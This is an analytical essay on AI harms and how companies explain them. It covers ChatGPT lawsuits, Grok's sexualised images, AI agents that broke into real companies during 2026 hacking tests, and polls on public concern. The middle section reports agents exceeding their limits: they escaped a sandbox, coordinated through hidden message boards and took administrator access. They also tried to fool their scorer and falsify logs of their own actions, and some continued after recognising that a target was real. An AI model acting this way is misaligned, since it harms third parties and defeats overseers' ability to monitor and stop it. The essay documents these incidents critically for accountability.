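There is better evidence that OpenAI knew about the danger. In its August 2024 report on GPT-4o, the company warned that users might form social relationships with the model and need other people less. The design was not unique to OpenAI. Tuquero cites an audit of 59 language models by researchers at the University of California, Davis, who found that expressions of intimacy rose quickly in mid-2024, when GPT-4o and some of its competitors came out. This supports a system-failure account, in which competition pushed several companies towards the same design.

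Lawyers for both the Raines and the Wans also compare OpenAI's handling of suicide and medical advice with its handling of copyright. OpenAI's published rules for its models don't let users override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but they give less force to its guidance on regulated medical advice. The comparison is good evidence of OpenAI's priorities, but weaker evidence that a flat refusal would have saved Adam, because a program that ends the conversation may leave a suicidal person alone. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's safety group, replies that mentioning a hotline while continuing to talk doesn't interrupt the harm, and he wants chatbots to stop engaging in conversations about mental health crises. Clinicians may reasonably disagree about that. It's harder to see what users would lose if a chatbot refused to write a schedule for stopping epilepsy drugs.

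Plaintiffs don't have to prove a bad motive to show a design defect. In California a product can be defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. These tests apply to ChatGPT only if it counts as a product. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings, and argues that the matter would be decided if a court agreed. That is too strong, since plaintiffs could still sue for negligence, though they would have to prove carelessness.

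An earlier case against another company, Character.AI, might have answered some of these questions. A Florida mother sued it in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. The National Law Review says the judge ruled that the chatbot was a product, while the defence lawyers at Mondaq say she left the question open. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, and the parties settled before anyone ruled on what caused the death. Character.AI has since stopped minors from talking directly with its chatbots, a much bigger change than adding alerts. This shows that a company can keep children out of such conversations if it is willing to lose users.

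### Victims who never used ChatGPT

OpenAI can't blame a death on the victim's misuse when the victim never used ChatGPT. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates have sued, alleging that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. In April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, a federal judge allowed both suits to continue. He made no finding about ChatGPT but noted that whether its design caused the murder is a separate question from whether it caused the suicide.

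The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University similarly alleges that ChatGPT discussed with the accused gunman what would bring a shooting national attention, and either "failed to connect the dots" or was never designed to recognise the threat (Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*). Defendants in such cases traditionally argue that a person who deliberately kills is responsible for the killing, but this defence is weaker if the defendant could have foreseen the killing.

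In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI later confirmed that it had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 over violent content. It had not told the police because it saw no sign of a credible and imminent plan. This was consistent with its published policy, which was to consider a referral only when reviewers found an imminent threat to other people. OpenAI had enforced its rule against misuse, and critics blamed it for stopping there. If the threshold for referral were lower, however, even a good detector would report many people who were writing fiction or venting, because OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users.

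### Suits about what OpenAI said

On 14 October 2026, eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI separately under their consumer protection laws. They allege that the company promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks, and that it collected children's data without proper safeguards. According to Mint (2026), the states want civil penalties and orders against misleading claims, and some want the data deleted. OpenAI replied that "no system is perfect" and that it would keep improving its protections.

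The states refer to the families' cases, but they probably don't need to prove that ChatGPT caused a death. Similarly, the regulators who pursued Facebook didn't need to prove that an advertisement had changed a vote. The states have to show that OpenAI's public statements didn't match what it knew, and they could use statements like Altman's claim to have mitigated the serious problems. OpenAI's best reply is that it announced in August 2025 that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, though it did so in a blog post that few parents would have seen.

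### Grok's images

There was little dispute that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised pictures of real people. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to make them appear undressed or nearly so, and Grok posted the results in public. Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He later said that Grok made images only when users asked for them.

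Both statements blame users, many of whom deserved it. But X ran the tool that made the pictures and the site that published them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million, or roughly two-thirds, were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The group's definition of "sexualised" was broad and included pictures of people in underwear and swimwear, but two-thirds is still too large a share to be an edge case.

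X first limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers. In mid-January, after regulators in Britain and California opened investigations, it announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Reporters soon found ways around the block, but X had been able to announce it about two weeks after the complaints began, without waiting for its users to change their behavior.

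## Whether the AI agent break-ins of 2026 were test errors or a loss of control

X could blame Grok's users, but the companies whose AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 mostly could not, because their own staff or contractors had set the agents to work, usually in tests of how well a model can hack. Developers run these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. In a typical test, the agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The testers switch off some of the model's usual safeguards to see everything it can do. To keep the attacks harmless, they rely on a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no route to the outside.

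### OpenAI's two accounts

Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and didn't find out until 20 July that the agents belonged to OpenAI. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned this when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

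In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said the models had been "hyperfocused" on a hacking test called ExploitGym and had entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers. It added that its own security team had discovered the activity. The team noticed something odd on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had stopped the intruders and told the public about them.

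OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, attributes the break-in to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": some of the test's tasks were impossible, the models kept trying for a very long time, and they led one another astray by exchanging messages. According to the report, the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have flagged what the agents did. In OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI was thus presenting the break-in as an edge case that had little bearing on the product its customers use.

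Most of the evidence against the first of these claims comes from OpenAI's own account:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents leaving each other messages in a shared software store and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July trouble didn't know what this meant |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test could go on |
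| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store | It took the store offline, tightened access and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents rebuilt their message board and got back onto the internet | It noticed nothing until another alert on 19 July |

OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight explains the May sighting better than the June alert, because on 27 June the staff responsible for judging such alerts reviewed it, understood that agents were using the store to communicate, and let the test continue. Managers at Babcock & Wilcox had likewise failed to act on the Davis-Besse memo.

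The "confluence" doesn't look very rare either. The people who built ExploitGym had already warned that some tasks might be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that cheating and probing for weaknesses had increased during the main model's training, and that the training had rewarded some of this behavior.

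Whether the agents' behaviour was typical depends on which agents one counts. Of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched that week, about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, or at most 3.5%. But only about 1,200 agents used the message board, and 58% of those joined the attack. The 3.5% figure is reassuring only if agents rarely find a way to communicate with each other.

### An open connection at the testing company

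Anthropic started checking its own tests two days after OpenAI's admission. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which disclosed that its Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations, the first in April. Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm that runs hacking tests for several AI companies, had provided the test environment. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding" between the two firms. In one exercise, the made-up target had the same name as a real company's website.

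Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more in the test setup than in what the model was trying to do. It promised to fix its side "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It also said its case differed from OpenAI's because it had found the incidents itself and Claude had used an open path instead of breaking out. Both points are fair, although Anthropic only looked because OpenAI had admitted to its own incidents.

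Meta commented publicly only after a reporter had the story. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached another company and, according to one source, changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach on 5 August in a statement that NPR's Huo (2026) called "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Meta attributed the breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", as quoted by Willison.

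Google waited longest to acknowledge its case. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, and Irregular told Google so in late July, but Google confirmed it only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Google explained its silence by saying the model had done no damage and had stopped when it realised its mistake. Google also likened the episode to a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies invite outsiders to find flaws in their systems and pay them for it, but these three companies had not invited Gemini.

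Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said of Gemini, "In this case, the model acted appropriately." Before it stopped, Gemini had guessed one company's password and used login details it found online to enter two others. Anthropic judged similar conduct more strictly, saying that one of its models had gone further than it should have, even though that model also stopped on its own after realising that its target was real.

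Some of the press accepted the companies' explanation. Kerns (2026) wrote in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the details pointed to "human error".

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who spoke first | Hugging Face, about the break-in | Anthropic | The press | The press |
| Time from learning of it to telling the public | One day | Six days | About two weeks at most, if Irregular told it first | At least seven weeks |
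| Cause named | Misaligned models, impossible tasks, an unknown software flaw | Open internet connection in a test | Irregular's misconfiguration | Mistaken identity in a test with an open connection |
| Where it put the fault | Its models and its own safeguards | Itself and Irregular | Irregular | Not with the model |
| Remedy | Stricter isolation, monitoring and training | Monitoring, closer checks on contractors, outside review | An investigation | Irregular said it had fixed its test |

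Each disclosure led to the next. Hugging Face caught an intruder, OpenAI then admitted responsibility, Anthropic checked its records and told Irregular, Irregular alerted its other customers, and reporters got Meta and Google to confirm the rest. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. If Hugging Face had also missed its intruder, the public might have learned of the break-ins much later.

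The complaint in Australia was also about delay. The developer was slow to tell the government about an incident involving the government's Medicare portal, and in October the developer admitted that its response had been "not good enough".

### Test error, negligence or loss of control

Misconfiguration explains how agents got out of Irregular's tests, but The Record distinguishes those incidents from the one at Hugging Face, which it calls a genuine sandbox escape. Meta obscured this difference by saying that its model had acted similarly to other companies' models. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* went further and said that every incident so far had involved Irregular's environment. OpenAI did have a separate incident in that environment, which probably caused the confusion.

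Critics also grouped the cases together, but to the opposite effect. In a letter to Meta on 7 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote of models' "successful efforts" to gain internet access from several sandboxes and of "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior". But nothing had blocked internet access in Irregular's tests, and the agents were following an instruction to attack something.

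An open connection explains how the agents reached real companies but not what they did once they had reason to think the companies were real. Six of Anthropic's test runs got into real systems. In four of them, all with an older model called Opus 4.7, Claude recognised that the system was real and continued anyway. In the fifth, Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Its software ran on 15 real computers. The model stopped only in the sixth. Six runs are too few to give a rate, and the list leaves out any run in which Claude noticed in time and never broke in. But they show that the setup wasn't the whole problem. Further evidence comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, which gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. According to The Record, the model deceived real software developers.

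The evidence for negligence is stronger. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped its hacking tests that day and had found all three incidents among 141,006 test runs by the next. It had missed the first for about three months, though a two-day check would have found it. Anthropic agrees that real-time monitoring or a more thorough reading of the logs would have helped. OpenAI had less excuse, because its monitoring had worked and its staff had let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took this view, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, found significant gaps in the company's monitoring and governance. The companies can reply that nobody had seen agents do this before, which reasonably excuses their failure to predict a message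 board. But they were testing hacking ability with the safeguards off, so they should obviously have watched for attempts to get out.

Loss of control usually means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. By that standard, OpenAI lost control only temporarily. Once it knew what was happening, it stopped the ExploitGym runs within about a day, and by 25 July it had halted all work on the main model. But for 11 days agents did things that nobody at OpenAI had asked for or noticed, so the company could not stop them. The agents had also recovered from one clean-up, and on 19 July agents running a different model used material left behind by the earlier ones to regain administrator access.

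The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, thinks the same thing could happen outside a laboratory. He argues that personal AI agents have what a computer worm needs to spread if they can leave each other messages through e-mail or shared documents. Nobody has shown this with agents in ordinary use. But fixing Irregular's setup wouldn't address his argument, because it doesn't depend on a badly configured test.

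### "The AI did it"

Critics also argue that companies shift blame from themselves to the machine when they describe these events in sentences like those in OpenAI's reports, where "models circumvented controls" and "agents exploited" vulnerabilities. This would be the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, with the machine taking the blame for the humans.

People at OpenAI made the decisions that led to the attack. They trained a model to be unusually persistent, gave it impossible tasks and a lot of time, turned off its safeguards, let every agent share the same login, and kept the test going after an alert. The charge that OpenAI's report hides these decisions is only partly fair, because the report describes all of them but doesn't say who made them or who should have decided differently. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*,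 points out that the report also omits the instructions the agents received.

Unlike OpenAI, the other three companies mostly blamed the test and defended the model. This is partly because their agents had an open connection and OpenAI's didn't, but commercial interest may also be a reason. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI says it never meant to release, so blaming that model did limited damage to its products. Anthropic and Meta were defending models that they sell or promote.

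Calling a break-in "accidental" is useful to a company because American hacking law mostly punishes people who enter a computer intentionally. The word helps less when the company is sued for carelessness, and in California the company can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm on its own.

### Why a company would make its own accident bigger

After Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon, the companies involved tried to downplay the event. OpenAI at first seemed to do the reverse. On the same day that its technical report described a rare coincidence, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world. A warning shot implies that something worse may follow, which seems at odds with a rare coincidence that probably won't recur. Both descriptions can be true if such coincidences are rare now but will become common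 once more agents are as capable, which is roughly what OpenAI argues.

Calling an accident enormous can still serve the company that caused it. TEPCO's president did this after the tsunami, and "unprecedented" likewise suggests that nobody could have foreseen the attack. OpenAI also said that the lessons "extend to the entire AI industry" and that other companies' models would soon be as capable, which makes its failure look like an industry-wide problem. An attack by a company's models also advertises their abilities, and OpenAI's first statement ended by inviting security teams to apply for access to the models.

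In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* says the break-ins prompted the call and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. A slowdown that binds everyone would suit a company that is already ahead, and executives risk little by endorsing one that may never happen. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that President Trump had rejected limits on AI development because he worried more about losing ground to China.

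Sincere belief probably explains more than the critics allow, though. OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs and locked away a family of models, both to its own disadvantage. People with no model to sell have also described the attack in similar terms. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. She works for an organisation that exists to measure AI's dangers, so she isn't neutral either, but she had read the agents' messages.

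### Investigators by invitation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account of any of these incidents. In it, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the safety group Redwood Research describe what they found in about 1,300 agents' records and more than 70,000 messages and files.

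The investigators contradicted OpenAI's claim that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. They found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other. The agents wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, which is more worrying than stealing answers. They also studied ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small successful tests of this. OpenAI's technical report still mostly described stolen answers, though its blog post that day acknowledged that most agents already had them.

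OpenAI had agreed to all this in advance, and it set the limits:

- The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the first signs in May and the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems.
- How well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it ran its own investigation, and whether its planned fixes were adequate were all out of scope.
- OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't already public. The investigators say that, except where they note it, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.
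- They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

They needed that access because three people could not read so much material in six days. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to accept the agents' point of view, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

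The investigators also admitted, as few inquiries do, that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and there is good reason to believe their account of what the agents did, since they corrected the company that had let them in. The greater weakness is that outsiders examined what the agents did, while OpenAI examined what its own people did, with help from advisers it had hired. Readers therefore have only the company's account of the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. With the work divided this way, even a completely honest outside report will tend to make the story about the AI rather than the company.

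METR wants to go further, with independent investigations that would trace bad behaviour back to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's remedies would work, The Decoder reports. These could take weeks or months. Irregular, the testing company, has been less open than its customers. When it published its "key findings" in August, The Record found no new information in them, not even the number of incidents.

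### What a senator asked

Blunt Rochester's letter to Meta focused on the company's decisions. She wrote that "misconfigurations" by testing partners were unacceptable when the stakes were so high, and called for federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure. She asked who at Meta could approve running a model with fewer safeguards, whether staff had followed their own procedures, whether anyone was watching the test in real time, and whether Meta's test setup had encouraged the model to misbehave. She also requested complete transcripts and a timeline with exact times.

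Answers to the senator's questions would do more to settle whether Meta was negligent than any description of what Muse Spark did. She gave Meta until 7 September to reply. But a letter from one senator has no legal force, and if Meta doesn't want to answer, it can send a reply as brief as its first statement.

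## Whether a company's account reduces lasting concern

When Meta blames a testing firm for a break-in, or OpenAI blames a user who broke its terms, critics fear that the explanation will work and people will stop worrying. Their argument has several steps:

1. Developers describe incidents as misuse, user error or edge cases.
2. The public accepts the description.
3. People who accept it don't hold the incident against the technology as a whole.
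4. Their concern therefore fades.
5. Without public concern, governments leave the rules alone.

Developers mostly describe incidents this way, though OpenAI also called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot. But if each of the other four steps were 70% likely given the ones before it, the whole argument would be less than 25% likely to hold.

### What experiments show about blame

The communication scholar Timothy Coombs developed situational crisis communication theory, the best-known theory of how companies should respond to a crisis. It is based on the idea that people judge a company by how responsible they think it was. Coombs sorted crises into three groups. In a victim crisis, such as sabotage or a natural disaster, the company is also harmed. In an accidental crisis, such as an equipment failure, the company meant no harm. Preventable crises include fraud, rule-breaking and accidents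 caused by human error. Under this scheme, blaming its own operators should hurt a company more than blaming a machine. The misuse defence should serve it better, because it makes the company look like a victim of its customer.

Claeys, Cauberghe and Vyncke (2010) tested Coombs's theory in *Restoring Reputations in Times of Crisis*. They gave 316 people in Belgium one of nine versions of a story, combining the three kinds of crisis with three responses: denying the crisis, playing it down, or apologising and making amends. Preventable crises did the most damage to the company's reputation, as predicted, and making amends repaired it best. But matching the response to the kind of crisis, the theory's main advice, made no significant difference.

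Ma and Zhan (2016) pooled about two dozen studies in *Effects of Attributed Responsibility and Response Strategies on Organizational Reputation*. The more responsible people thought a company was, the worse they rated it (r = −0.54). The correlation between a well-matched response and a good reputation was only 0.23. People's beliefs about the cause seem to matter much more than how the company words its reply.

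That supports critics who say the contest over causes is worth winning, but these experiments don't test everything the argument depends on. The story typically states what caused the crisis, so participants don't have to decide whether to believe the company, and no critic responds. Participants also rate the company within minutes, whereas lasting concern is worry about a technology a year or more later.

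Experiments on AI give reasons to expect both outcomes. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imagined crashes in which a car controlled by both a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. If only one had made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had, people blamed the machine less. This fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone and suggests that the public will be receptive to accounts that attribute AI accidents to operator error.

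However, people also generalise from one AI system to others. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung report 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on mistakes in public services such as disability benefits. Participants were more likely to generalise from an algorithm's mistake to other algorithms than from an official's identical mistake to other officials. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) found a similar effect in *The AI Double Standard*. In their first experiment, with 720 people, an assistant's immoral act made participants think worse of all assistants of its kind, whether chatbot or human. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and participants generalised only from the AI.

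So someone might blame the user for an incident and still trust AI less because of it. AI companies tell people that an incident was misuse or an edge case in the hope that they won't generalise from it, but none of these experiments tested that practice.

### Polls before and after four disasters

Pollsters have mostly asked whether people support a technology, not whether they believe a company. Their polls can still show how far opinion moved after a disaster and how long the change lasted, but only if the question is worded the same way before and after. *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a review in Resources of more than forty polls from the ten months after the accident, shows that opposition to new reactors could shift by 40 percentage points depending on how strongly the question promised that they would be safe.

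The table uses four poll series from three pollsters. The Harris figures come from that review. Gallup asked whether nuclear operations should be cut back until stricter rules were in place. The other two rows come from Pew Research Center's *March 2012 Political Survey Final Topline* (2012).

| Event | Question | Before | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Build more nuclear plants? (Harris, supporters' lead over opponents) | 26 points | 1 point | 12 points, January 1980 |
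| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Cut back nuclear operations? (Gallup, yes) | 40%, 1976 | 66%, 1979 | 55%, 1980 |
| Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | Allow more offshore drilling? (Pew Research Center, in favour) | 63%, February 2010 | 44%, June 2010 | 57%, March 2011; 65%, March 2012 |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Promote more use of nuclear power? (Pew Research Center, Americans in favour) | 45%, October 2010 | 39%, March 2011 | 44%, March 2012 |

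Support for drilling fell by 19 points and fully recovered within two years. Three Mile Island had a longer effect, since supporters of new reactors had regained less than half of their lost lead nine months later. Fukushima had little effect on opinion in the United States. Support for nuclear power in Pew's polling fell six points after the accident, but this was no more than the usual drift, since it had already fallen from 52% to 45% between February and October 2010 without any nuclear accident.

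In Japan, Fukushima affected public opinion for more than a decade. In the Asahi Shimbun's polls, supporters of restarting idle reactors didn't outnumber opponents until February 2023, when 51% were in favour. TEPCO's claim that the tsunami was unforeseeable had failed in Japan, while abroad the industry had presented the accident as a Japanese problem. Critics would predict this difference between Japan and other countries if the company's account matters, but distance explains it just as well, because the Japanese had also lived through the evacuation.

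Trust in Facebook fell after the Cambridge Analytica story, but the share of American adults using it did not. In surveys by the Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, 79% of Facebook users agreed in 2017 that the company was committed to protecting their privacy, but only 27% did a week after the story broke. Pew Research Center surveys found that 68% of American adults used Facebook in January 2018 and 69% a year later. Pew also found that the share who thought technology companies were good for the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019, but those years included other scandals, such as Russian interference in the 2016 election.

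### Why drilling recovered and nuclear power didn't

In these two cases, a company's success in the framing contest did not decide how long concern lasted. The nuclear industry largely won the argument about deaths at Three Mile Island, while BP lost the argument about blame, yet support for drilling recovered much more easily than support for nuclear power. According to the sociologist Rosa's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, most Americans supported nuclear power before 1979 and were ambivalent afterwards. By March 1999, 60% opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour.

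One explanation is that the public cared less about deaths or blame than about whether the accident was isolated or typical. In three national polls taken soon after Three Mile Island, between 50% and 75% of respondents rejected the idea that it was a freak occurrence. A year after the Gulf spill, 64% of Americans saw it as an accident they didn't expect to see often, according to YouGov's *One Year After the BP Oil Spill, Americans Are Ready to Drill* (2011). On this question the public sided with the industry, even though the presidential commission had blamed "systemic" causes three months earlier.

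BP's bad reputation may even have helped the rest of the industry. In the same YouGov poll, 60% of respondents would give drilling permits to companies that met new safety standards, but fewer than half would give one to BP.

This comparison has weaknesses. The pollsters asked about Three Mile Island within weeks of the accident but about the Gulf spill a year later, and concern about the reactor might have faded after a year too. Drivers who wanted cheap petrol may also have been more willing to call the spill unusual, so their support for drilling may have shaped their view of the spill, rather than the reverse.

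Fear of another accident did not reliably turn people against nuclear power either. *The accident heard around the world*, in *Resources*, compares polls taken abroad after Three Mile Island. Only 13% of the French thought their country was immune from such an accident, and 81% of Canadians thought one was possible in theirs. Opposition rose sharply in Canada, but if anything it fell in France.

In the United States, people's ratings of nuclear safety hardly changed. The week after the accident, 30% told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe", only two points more than in October 1978. The rise in opposition may have had more to do with trust. Majorities in several polls thought Metropolitan Edison had concealed the danger, and *Nuclear reactions*, a journal article on these attitudes, reports that trust in the nuclear industry reached an all-time low. If distrust drove the rise in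 opposition, the utility's hopeful statements probably hurt the industry, even if they helped the company in the first few hours.

Many people accepted the industry's later message that it had learned from the accident, but concern about another one persisted and support did not recover. In a 1999 Associated Press poll, 60% thought nuclear plants had become safer, but half still expected a serious accident at an American plant, the same share as ten years earlier. Support for using nuclear power fell ten points over the decade, to 45%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*.

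### Prices, later events and the news

Some of the change in public opinion that people attribute to accidents happened before them. Gallup found that opposition to a nuclear plant in people's own area rose from 45% in 1976 to 60% in April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident. But Harris had already measured 56% in October 1978, and a CBS News–*New York Times* poll that repeated the Harris question soon after the accident found almost no change.

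By June 1986, six weeks after the industry ran advertisements about why Chernobyl couldn't happen in America, local opposition had reached 73%. The advertisements may have limited the rise, but they clearly didn't prevent it.

Accounts also differ on which later events mattered. Rosa writes in his 2001 article that Chernobyl "crystallized" opposition. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support* describes an analysis in which he found that Chernobyl had little effect and linked the growth of opposition in the early 1980s to the argument over nuclear weapons in Europe.

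Energy prices probably explain much of the recovery in support for drilling. Petrol cost 17% more in March 2012 than at the start of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poll* (2012). Gallup's *U.S. Oil Drilling Gains Favor With Americans* (2011) had pointed to rising oil prices a year earlier, when the share of Americans who worried a great deal about energy had grown from 38% to 46%. But prices can't explain all of the recovery. Petrol prices barely moved between June and October 2010, yet support for drilling in Pew's polls rose from 44% to 51%, a third of the eventual recovery. The obvious cause is that BP had stopped the leak.

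Energy prices also affect support for nuclear power. Gallup thinks cheap oil and gas explain most of the fall in support from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Nuclear Energy* makes the same connection. This suggests that the polls may understate the effect of Three Mile Island, because the accident happened during an oil shock that should have made reactors more attractive.

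Of the things that can reduce concern, a decline in news coverage is the one companies can most easily mistake for the success of their own account. In the Harris series, supporters of new reactors had regained a 19-point lead by August 1979, as the accident left the headlines. The lead disappeared again when the Kemeny Commission reported in late October, and twice that autumn, more people opposed new reactors than supported them. If the public had accepted the industry's account over the summer, a report that didn't call for a halt to construction shouldn't have changed so many minds. The report did contain new criticism, but the simpler explanation is that many people had stopped thinking about the accident without being persuaded.

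Each disaster happened once, with one set of company statements, so nobody can use these polls to measure how opinion would have moved if the company had said something else.

### Whether policy follows concern

The last step of the argument holds only if governments act when people are worried and stop when they aren't. After the Gulf spill, however, the Obama administration lifted its ban on new deepwater drilling before public support for drilling recovered. The ban ended on 12 October 2010, and in a Pew poll that began the next day, support was still 12 points below its level before the spill.

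Three Mile Island doesn't fit well either. The NRC tightened its rules after 1979 even as support for new reactors was recovering. No American company ordered another reactor for decades, but Rosa notes that the last order dates from 1978, the year before the accident. The companies had other reasons to stop, such as high costs and slow growth in demand for electricity.

### What polls on AI can show so soon

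Americans were worried about AI well before AI agents broke into anything. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five good surveys with different wording, and in every one more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Pew had found the same 52% in August 2023, up from 38% the previous December. ChatGPT had come out only weeks before the December survey, and the main development between those two surveys was its spread to a mass audience rather than an accident.

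The best series for testing the effect of the break-ins comes from Quinnipiac University, which has asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives:

| Date of release | More harm | More good |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% |

The figures for 2025 come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the latest from its *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Concern rose 11 points in the year that included the first lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide, OpenAI's misuse defence and the Grok images. Whatever its effect in court, that defence didn't stop the public's view of AI from getting worse. Concern didn't rise between March and September 2026, though Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed or confirmed the agents' break-ins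 by then.

Other polls show a small rise. Reuters and Ipsos found in September that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and a change between two polls of that size has to be about four points before chance is an unlikely explanation. In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026 (Gallup (2026)), so the latest increase only returned it to about its 2023 level.

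Some poll questions have no earlier results for comparison. In October, 64% told AP-NORC pollsters that AI was developing too fast (Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026)). That may reflect the break-ins, but it may also reflect executives' calls for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed that news. When the companies themselves say that AI is dangerous, polls can't show whether playing down an incident would have reassured people.

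These polls also came within four months of the first disclosure, too soon to measure lasting concern. Observers could have wrongly concluded in August 1979 that the effect of Three Mile Island was mostly over, or in June 2010 that drilling had permanently lost public support because of the Gulf spill.

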